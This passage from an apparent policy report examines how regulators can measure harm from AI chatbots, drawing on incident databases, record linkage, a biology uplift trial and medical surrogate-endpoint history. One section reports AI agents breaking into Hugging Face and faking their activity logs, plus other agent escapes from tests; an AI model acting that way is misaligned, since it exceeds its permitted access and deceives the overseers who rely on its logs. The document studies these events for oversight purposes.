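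Outsiders can do little of this checking. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, complains in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that no independent source exists to corroborate what AI firms publish about use. A regulator could send a few inspectors to relabel a random sample of conversations on the firm's premises, without taking copies. This would still intrude on some users, but on far fewer than publishing or sharing them would.

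### Traffic outside the sample

A rate applies only to the conversations that the firm could have sampled. Anthropic's pilot excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those using its API, which lets other firms' software send requests to a model. For its programming tool, the pilot sampled only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training. If people who discuss private matters are less likely to agree, such a sample will contain too few of them.

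Models may also behave differently in the missing traffic, because an operator can add its own instructions and filters or leave filters out. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how their APIs differ from their consumer chatbot apps.

Suppose the invented firm also supplies its model to a companion app, where 5,000 conversations a week show signs of suicidal intent and 20% of those get a harmful reply. The firm could truthfully report 500 harmful replies and a rate of 5% for its own service. Including the app would bring the total to 1,500 harmful replies in 15,000 conversations, a rate of 10%. The app's operator is better placed to sample the app's conversations, so a regulator may need reports from both firms. Each report should state how much of the firm's traffic the sample covers.

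Neither kind of report would cover a model that people download and run on their own computers. Researchers could ask those users to donate conversations, but donors would choose what to share, and nobody knows how many conversations there are in total.

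## Measuring the harm itself

A behaviour rate covers only the chatbot's replies. If a user of the invented service reads a description of a suicide method, closes the app and is hospitalised that night, the firm's log looks the same as if the user had phoned a friend and gone to bed. Measuring the harm therefore requires data from hospitals, coroners, relatives or the users themselves. The delays in the table are approximate because they vary by country and type of harm.

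| Source | Who holds the data | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The firm, then an authority | Days or weeks after the firm finds out | Omits events that nobody noticed or that the law doesn't cover |
| Public incident databases | Non-profits and the OECD | Days to years | Favours dramatic stories in English |
| Death and hospital records | Registrars, coroners, hospitals | Months to years | Rarely mentions AI |
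| Fraud complaints | Police, consumer agencies, banks | Weeks for a complaint, up to a year or more for totals | Omits victims who don't notice or don't complain |
| Population surveys | Survey researchers | Months | Faulty memory, refusals, and no answers from the dead |
| Linked records | Researchers with access to two or more sets of records | Months to years | Omits people who refuse or whom nobody can match |
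| Controlled trials | The research team | Months to years | Participants and tasks differ from real life |

Death records cover severe harm well because most rich countries record nearly every death, whether or not anybody complains. But a death certificate gives the cause of death and doesn't record what the person had been reading. A small effect would also be hard to detect in the total. If a country has 5,000 suicides a year, chance alone will often move that number by 100 or so, and 50 extra deaths caused by chatbots would not stand out.

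Fraud complaints are more likely to mention AI, but only if the victim realises the voice on the phone was synthetic. Otherwise the complaint looks like one about ordinary fraud. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether deepfake scams were becoming more or less dangerous per use. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak denominator, the population that fraudsters might target. They used this instead of the number of people actually targeted because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed ones go unreported.

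Surveys can find harms that nobody reported. Mengesha and colleagues think both surveys and data from firms are necessary when a harm is very common, like sexual deepfakes made without consent, or too private to report, like self-harm. But the surveys they cite mostly ask about use. In one from October 2025, 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support. This helps estimate how many people could be harmed, but doesn't show how many were.

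Rare harms are hard to measure with surveys, as they are hard to detect with filters, because false positives can outnumber real cases. If 1 in 1,000 adults lost money to a cloned voice last year, a survey of 2,000 people should find two victims. If 1% of the others misread the question and answer yes, the survey will also count about 20 people who lost nothing.

Linking records would fill the largest gap. A trusted body could match account details from a chatbot firm with patient details from hospitals, remove the names and let researchers study what followed each conversation. This would intrude seriously on people's privacy even with good safeguards, and the results would omit anyone who had signed up under a false name.

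### Who should have to report

Most laws require the firm to report. This makes sense for information about use, since Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of it. It works less well for injuries and worst for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves, so Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain.

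Other industries already collect reports from many parties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments all contribute information about pesticide injuries. It also cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. AI firms should not expect anything like 91%, because a doctor may have no reason to ask about a chatbot, whereas a pilot usually notices a bird strike.

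A sensible division would give each party duties that match what it can see. The operator would report the incidents it learns about and keep the relevant logs. Hospitals and coroners would record AI involvement when they find it, and an authority could then ask the operator for the conversation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy think tank, likewise recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, the operator may no longer have the log when a coroner asks for it.

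The main objection is the burden on hospitals, which are busy and mostly treat injuries that have nothing to do with AI. A regulator could start with a few hospitals and a single question about chatbot use after self-harm. Firms should still have to look for harm themselves, because a duty to report only what they know rewards firms that don't investigate. At a minimum, they should provide a complaints channel for users and relatives, which would be cheap. According to Wei and Heim, China has required generative AI services to provide one for users since 2023.

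### Two entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025

Public incident databases are the easiest source to consult, but an event has to pass through six stages to reach one. Mengesha and colleagues list them:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. A record exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definitions.

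The losses compound across stages, so if half of the remaining events survived each stage, only 1 in 64 would appear in the database. The chance of inclusion also varies widely, from good for a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States to almost nil for a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases to answer their question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, mostly news articles, which editors check. The other, the OECD's monitor, uses software to collect and classify news stories.

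| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AI Incident Database, estimated cases in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| OECD monitor, separate real cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Researchers' own estimate of bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

Both 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database concern individual suicides. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six describe individual people, three describe safety tests in which nobody came to harm, and three each combine many cases. Two of the combined entries account for nearly all of the very large rise in estimated cases. One concerns chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The other concerns OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which describes exposure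 rather than harm.

The OECD's monitor has a different fault. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may count an article published a week after the first reports as a separate incident. When the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories by hand, they reduced 77 entries to three cases, in which four people were harmed.

Most bad replies do not lead to an injury, so the gap between a handful of cases and 4 million bad conversations does not measure under-reporting. Nobody knows how many injuries there were. A regulator can use a cleaned count as a lower limit and learn from the stories how a harm comes about. The trend is much less useful, because 123 named contributors sent in 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. A change in what a few dozen people read could look like a change in how often harm occurs.

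### Harm after use and harm from use

Even complete records of injuries would not show what caused them. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, and some would have injured themselves without using one.

Suppose the 10,000 conversations with signs of suicidal intent in the invented service each come from a different user, and 2,000 of these users were in acute crisis when they opened the app. Linked hospital records show that 80 of the 10,000 users injured themselves within 30 days, including 7 of the 500 who received a harmful reply.

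| | Injured after a harmful reply | Injured without one |
|---|---|---|
| Users in acute crisis | 6 of 300 (2%) | 34 of 1,700 (2%) |
| Other users | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 39 of 7,800 (0.5%) |
| All users | 7 of 500 (1.4%) | 73 of 9,500 (0.8%) |

In this example, the harmful replies caused none of the injuries, because the risk is the same in both columns once users in acute crisis are separated from the rest. Those users were more likely to injure themselves and also more likely to get a harmful reply, perhaps because they kept the conversation going for longer. A newspaper could still truthfully report that 80 people injured themselves after using the chatbot and that the risk was nearly twice as high after a harmful reply.

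With real data, a researcher could divide the users this way only if somebody had recorded how ill they were. Chance alone could also hide a large effect, or create the appearance of one, when a group has only seven injuries.

The comparison also leaves out people who never used the chatbot, so it can't show whether the service as a whole raises or lowers the number of injuries. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents. If the chatbot persuaded some users to call a crisis line, the hospital records would not show it.

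In an individual case, if a transcript shows that a chatbot described a particular method and the user then used it, an investigator has good reason to think the reply contributed to the harm, even without a comparison group. That may be enough for an incident report or a lawsuit, but it doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to use the AI or not. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a difference in their results is evidence of the AI's effect.

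Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this design to study whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

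The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

AI may still have made a difference. The interval includes both a three-quarters cut in the success rate and more than a doubling of it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

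Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

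The trial is still valuable because it measured how beginners performed in the laboratory, which test scores can't do. The best models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

There are several limits on what a regulator can conclude:

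- **The models are old.** They date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.
- **The participants were beginners with AI too.** They had four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine.
- **The firms' safety classifiers were off.** The public versions of the same models might have helped less.
- **The trial measured laboratory skill, not an attack.** Participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials, combine the steps and release something harmful.

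Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

A trial that gave harmful replies to people in distress would be unethical, but the invented firm could randomly show users one of two reasonable crisis messages and compare the outcomes. If 0.8% of users injure themselves within 30 days, the firm would need about 88,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting a message that cut injuries by a fifth. The service has that many conversations with signs of suicidal intent in about nine weeks, so getting the hospital records would be harder than reaching enough users.

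### The Hugging Face breach and California's triggers

Regulators can collect incident reports without running trials or linking records, but the reports cover only events that meet a reporting trigger, the legal condition that makes a single event reportable. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a trigger can leave out. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to an independent investigation cited by the local news site Mission Local. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

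Three of the law's four triggers clearly do not fit, because they require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A California Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The trigger for deceptive models is a closer case. Faked logs look like deception of the developer, but the deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and that test was arguably not designed to provoke deception. Whether the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe is a matter of judgment. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks the breach may meet some parts of this trigger but doubts that it meets all of them. Snow's statement is one official's reading, and a court might disagree.

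The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these events triggered California's law either. A count of SB 53 reports would therefore have included none of the summer's most publicised AI incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill that the governor vetoed, considers this gap a mistake.

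OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach well, but it would probably not cover the Anthropic model that filed incomplete visa applications on a government website, because that model used a public form and took nothing confidential.

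OpenAI notified the European authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's brief. But the EU does not require independent investigations of such incidents or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Researchers may never see the data even if every firm complies.

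### Do recorded incidents lead to reports?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to check how often real incidents led to the steps the law requires. They used software to search published accounts of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, for words that suggest monitoring, reporting or other required steps. They found no evidence of a serious-incident report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 applied. For 77.1% of all the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

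These percentages do not measure how often firms broke the law. The two articles probably do not bind anyone until December 2027, so firms had no duty to file most of the missing reports. Any report a firm did file would be confidential, and a journalist might not know it existed. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence can reflect a lack of publicity as well as a failure to act.

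They also found that outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 95% of the incidents. This share is high largely because the database was built mainly from news stories, which rarely cover problems that a firm found and fixed quietly. They rated 87.5% of the incidents that firms detected themselves as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But the rating used the method of detection as one of its inputs, so some of the difference results from the rating method. Firms also detected only 24 of the incidents themselves.

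The study does show that someone who reads only public accounts can rarely tell whether a firm reported an incident. An authority could do better because it can compare its own files with a public database. Suppose it holds 40 reports of a certain kind of incident, the database lists 30, and 10 appear in both. Epidemiologists use such overlaps to estimate the total, including the events in neither source:

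estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

The authority would then know of 60 incidents and could infer about 60 more. The method assumes that appearing in one source does not make an event more likely to appear in the other. Dramatic events are probably more likely to appear in both, in which case the true total would be higher than 120.

### The case for reporting near misses

Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses can teach the same lessons as accidents without the injuries, and there are usually more of them. GovAI's first recommendation is to include near misses, and its second is to include incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both changes would help cover agents that escape from a test but do no damage. The Hugging Face breach was more than a near miss because the agents did break in. To cover cases like it, California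 would also need reporting triggers for events less severe than a catastrophe.

The main argument against a broad duty is that it could overwhelm the authority with reports. If each of the invented chatbot's 500 harmful replies a week counted as a near miss, the firm would send about 26,000 reports a year, and the authority's staff could easily overlook the important ones. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague or very broad duties produce poor data and discourage people from taking part. They recommend starting with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest.

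Voluntary reporting depends on trust. Wei and Heim point out that a system meant for learning will fail if firms expect to be fined for what they disclose, and that systems designed for both learning and punishment are rare. American aviation has eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbor", which would give firms some legal protection if they report early and candidly. The protection would need limits, or a firm could use a prompt report to avoid responsibility for a serious failure.

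Whether an AI event is reported individually or as a rate should depend on how common it is. An agent's escape from a test environment warrants its own report and an investigation, even if it harms nobody. Harmful replies that occur hundreds of times a week are better reported as a behaviour rate, with individual reports only for those that somebody has linked to an injury.

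## Testing whether a proxy tracks the harm

A regulator that relies on a proxy assumes that fewer people come to harm when the proxy improves. Medical researchers have tested assumptions like this for decades, because outcomes can take years to observe. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give an example from trials in one type of early breast cancer. It took about 13 years for 20% of the patients to die, but about 6 years for 20% to have either died or had their cancer return. A trial that counts both kinds of event can therefore finish in about half the time.

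The medical equivalent of a proxy indicator is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for an outcome.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test for a surrogate. As Weir and Taylor explain in *Informed decision‐making* (2022), he wanted a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers could then conclude that a drug with no effect on the surrogate had no effect on the true outcome either.

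Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions, which look like this in symbols (the vertical bar means "given"):

1. The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T)
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate: P(T | S) ≠ P(T)
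4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Condition 4 is the core of Prentice's criterion. He wrote it for the time until an event, using the hazard rate λ, which is the risk of the event at time *t* for somebody who has not yet had it:

λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t))

For the invented chatbot, Z could be the version of the model, S whether a user received a harmful reply, and T whether the user injured themselves within 30 days. Condition 4 then requires the risk of self-injury to be the same across versions among users who received a harmful reply, and also among users who did not.

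Suppose a new version gives half as many harmful replies but is so engaging that people in distress stay up all night talking to it. If lost sleep raises their risk, then among users who got no harmful replies, those using the new version are in more danger than those using the old one. Condition 4 fails, and the rate of harmful replies makes the new version look safer than it is.

Condition 4 is hard to confirm because researchers must show that no effect remains after accounting for the surrogate. A study that finds no remaining effect may have been too small to detect one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

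A proxy can track harm after one kind of change to an AI system but not after another. For example, the rate of harmful replies might track injuries when a firm retrains its model, but not when it gives the chatbot a memory of past conversations.

### Why correlation is not enough

A correlation between proxy and outcome satisfies only condition 3. In the invented hospital records, injuries were more common after a harmful reply, so a firm might infer that removing every harmful reply would cut injuries from 80 to about 77. But the number would stay at 80, because users in acute crisis accounted for the higher injury rate.

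Buyse and colleagues describe this problem and two others. The chatbot examples are invented.

| Problem | In cancer treatment | In a chatbot service |
|---|---|---|
| Another factor affects both measures | Low-risk patients do better on the surrogate and also live longer | Users in acute crisis get more harmful replies and have more injuries |
| The treatment also acts by another route | A drug improves the surrogate but has lethal side effects | A new model gives fewer harmful replies but keeps people awake |
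| People respond to the surrogate | Doctors give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain | The firm puts users with flagged conversations in touch with a counsellor |

Buyse and colleagues consider the last problem arguably the most important. If doctors give rescue treatment to patients who do badly on the surrogate, two drugs can differ on the surrogate and still lead to the same survival.

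Researchers therefore check a surrogate at two levels. At the individual level, they ask whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the outcome. At the trial level, they estimate treatment effects on both measures across several randomised trials and ask whether the effects on the surrogate predict the effects on the outcome. They usually report the trial-level result as R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. R² ranges from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

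A proxy can predict which patients will do better without predicting which treatments will work better. Some breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery, and some of them have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no invasive cancer left had a 56% lower rate of events such as recurrence or death than those with some remaining. But knowing that a drug cleared more tumours was almost no help in predicting whether it delayed recurrence or death, with a trial-level R² of only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

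Critics of that analysis point out that it had only 12 trials and mixed different treatments and tumour types. These are fair reasons to doubt that the surrogate is useless everywhere, but they aren't evidence that it works. Buyse and colleagues contrast the surrogate with the breast cancer measure that saved seven years, which had a trial-level R² of 0.85 across eight trials.

An AI regulator mostly needs trial-level evidence because it will use a proxy to judge changes, such as a new model or a stricter filter. A firm that shows only that users who get bad replies have worse outcomes has provided individual-level evidence, but it has not shown that a change that reduces bad replies also reduces harm.

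### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people who have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths too. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes the design. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out whose extra heartbeats they suppressed. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. Limiting the comparison to these patients should have given the drugs their best chance of saving lives.

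In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on them. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final death totals after an average of 10 months, and the trial's own report breaks them down by cause.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
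| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality. Patients on drugs that suppress these beats were about 2.4 times as likely to die.

Fainting, chest pain, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, and the researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people. A regulator who watched only non-fatal events would have thought the drugs harmless. This is a reason for caution about using near misses to estimate the rate of severe harm.

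The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the researchers stopped that part early, also because of excess deaths. The proxy is much harder to defend after three dangerous drugs than after one, which might have been bad luck.

A chatbot safeguard could fail in a similar way. If a model ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, harmful replies on the subject would nearly disappear, but some users might feel rejected and stop looking for help. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a regulator could not tell from a falling rate of harmful replies whether it does.

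### Accelerated approval in the United States

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a formal way to accept a proxy before anyone has proved that it is reliable. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a proxy, called a surrogate endpoint, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

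Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024:

- 102 (61%) had full approval, after a median of 3.1 years
- 30 (18%) had gone, after a median of 3.8 years
- 34 (20%) were still waiting for an answer

Full approval does not always mean that patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant improvement in survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate, a proxy measure, in the confirmatory trial as well.

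Many confirmatory trials are late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 278 accelerated approvals for all diseases up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had missed a planned completion date. In four cases the delay ranged from more than 5 years to nearly 12. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with late trials.

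HCPLive reports a worse figure from another study, in which 54 of 100 trials were late. The figures are compatible because the inspector general counted only trials that were still incomplete, while the other study also counted trials that finished after their deadline.

There is some evidence of improvement. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of approvals from 2013 to 2017 in which the time to withdraw a drug without proven benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. But the time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, and 15% of approvals with at least five years of follow-up still had trials running.

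When a drug is approved on the basis of a proxy, patients may be helped or harmed depending on whether the proxy is right. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, got early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 45% received drugs that extend survival, and 17% received drugs for uses that the companies or the FDA later withdrew. Early access added roughly 76,000 years of life, but three approvals produced more than two-thirds of that gain. If the FDA had required proof of survival first, some patients would have lost years of life. Similarly, a regulator that refuses every unproven AI proxy could be left with no information.

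Starting the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval seems to shorten the wait for full approval considerably. Among drugs that reached full approval, Tibau and colleagues found a median wait of 2.8 years if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Some of this difference may arise because companies start trials sooner for their most promising drugs. But once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

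In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, proposes requiring this in most cases. To count as under way, a trial must have a reasonable completion date, have made enough progress to make that date believable, and have enrolled its first participants.

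An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by accepting a plausible proxy for a fixed period, provided a study of the outcome has already started. If the study failed or never finished, the firm could no longer cite the proxy as evidence of safety.

### Self-driving cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has used both proxies and outcomes to regulate self-driving cars. Its best-known proxy was the disengagement, a switch from automated driving to human control. Firms with testing permits had to report disengagements from 2014, and journalists and investors could easily use the counts to rank companies. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also covered only testing, so a firm stopped reporting disengagements for cars it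 moved to full commercial service.

California's DMV dropped its disengagement reporting requirement in rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. Many of the comments behind this decision came from the industry, which had an interest in reporting less, but the argument is still a good one. A firm that tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel any doubt will report more disengagements than a firm that tells them to wait until a crash seems likely. The cautious firm will probably also have fewer crashes, so the proxy would rank the two firms in the wrong order.

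The new rules require different reports at different stages, which California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out.

| Measure | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within 5 days, with updates and monthly reports | Same | Same |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | – | Quarterly, mainly for cars that need a driver on standby |
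| Immobilisations | – | Monthly | Quarterly, mainly for cars that need no driver |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |

Collision reports started immediately, monthly reports in August 2026 and quarterly reports in September.

A system failure is a malfunction that stops the car from reliably doing its share of the driving and leads the human to take over. It is a closer proxy for danger than a disengagement, but the firm has to decide why the driver took over, and a firm that classifies doubtful cases as precautions will report fewer failures. Identifying an immobilisation, in which a driverless car stops and needs a person to move it, requires less judgement, though a stuck car may be more of a nuisance than a danger.

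Hard braking is difficult to interpret because it can be a mistake or exactly the right response to a child running into the road. A car that failed to notice the child would record no hard braking at all. The DMV narrowed its definition after firms objected that an earlier version would catch harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public. An event now counts only if all of these are true:

- the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour)
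- it brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second
- the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more

The speed limit condition focuses the count on roads where the California DMV thinks unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. It also leaves out many city streets, where cars encounter the most pedestrians.

The department's reasons rest on what each kind of event means, not on a statistical test of whether firms with more of these events have more crashes. The new reports should make such a test possible because firms now supply proxies, collisions and mileage for the same months. But firms don't report hard braking once their cars are in commercial service, so for that proxy the analysis can use only data from vehicle testing.

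### Crashes and deaths per mile

For collisions, California follows the federal order that requires firms to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It will keep the June 2025 version of the requirements even if the federal government withdraws the order. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate their own denominator, but with the mileage reports, researchers will be able to use miles reported by the firms, at least for California.

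A fall in the crash rate would not show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Firms must report some minor scrapes that a human driver would never report, so a comparison has to use the same kind of crash on similar roads.

Deaths are easier to define but much rarer. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars had the same death rate, the distance they would have to cover without a single death before chance became an unlikely explanation (less than 5%) is:

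3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles

The 3 is used because, when three deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. The 187 million miles that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025 would not be enough, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 11% chance of covering that distance without a death.

Detecting a moderate improvement takes far longer. Self-driving cars would need to drive about 15 billion miles, or 80 years at the 2025 level, to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one. They would need more miles if the human death rate on comparable roads is lower than 1.2 per 100 million miles.

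For this reason, regulators will probably rely on crashes with injuries for some time. These crashes are a harm in themselves, but they can mislead when used as a proxy for deaths. Self-driving cars might avoid most low-speed collisions but still handle rare motorway emergencies badly. Injuries would then fall faster than deaths, and a regulator who assumed the same ratio of deaths to injuries as for human drivers would overestimate the number of lives saved.

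### A procedure for an AI proxy

The same reasoning gives a regulator four steps for testing a proxy such as a rate of harmful replies:

1. **State the causal path.** The firm writes down how a change to the system should alter the proxy and how the proxy should alter the harm. It also lists other routes to the same harm, and any action that its staff or software take in response to the proxy.
2. **Measure the proxy and the outcome together.** Both figures should cover the same users and the same period, with the date of every change to the model and its safeguards.
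3. **Compare changes.** For each new version at each firm, researchers calculate how much the proxy changed and how much the outcome changed, then check whether one predicts the other.
4. **Repeat the test after each major change.** This includes a new model, a new group of users or a new response to flagged conversations.

Suppose researchers have data on four updates to chatbots like the invented one. Each figure is the change in a rate among users who show signs of suicidal intent.

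| Update | Crisis referrals | Harmful replies | Injuries within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30% | −50% | −4% |
| B | −70% | 0% | 0% |
| C | +5% | −20% | −2% |
| D | −10% | +40% | +3% |

In this table, changes in harmful replies predict changes in injuries almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. For crisis referrals, the R² is about 0.26. Update B, for example, cut referrals by 70% but did not change the number of injuries. A regulator with these results would have good reason to prefer the rate of harmful replies as a proxy, although four updates are far too few to rely on.

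The last column is the hardest to measure. If 0.8% of users in distress injure themselves within 30 days, researchers would need about 2.4 million such users, split between the old and new versions, for an 80% chance of detecting the 4% fall from update A. The invented service would take more than four and a half years to reach that number. An estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of such distress each week, so ChatGPT could reach it much sooner, though many of them would be the same people from week to week.

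Smaller firms could pool their results if they used the same definitions. They should compare changes within each firm rather than overall levels, because their users start with different levels of risk. A firm can also randomly assign users to two versions when both are reasonable.

When researchers cannot test the whole path from a proxy to the harm, they can test part of it. OpenAI, for example, checked its deployment simulation's forecasts against behaviour in real conversations but not against injuries. Even if a test predicts harmful replies well and harmful replies predict injuries, the test score may not track injuries, because an update that improves the score could still harm people in another way.

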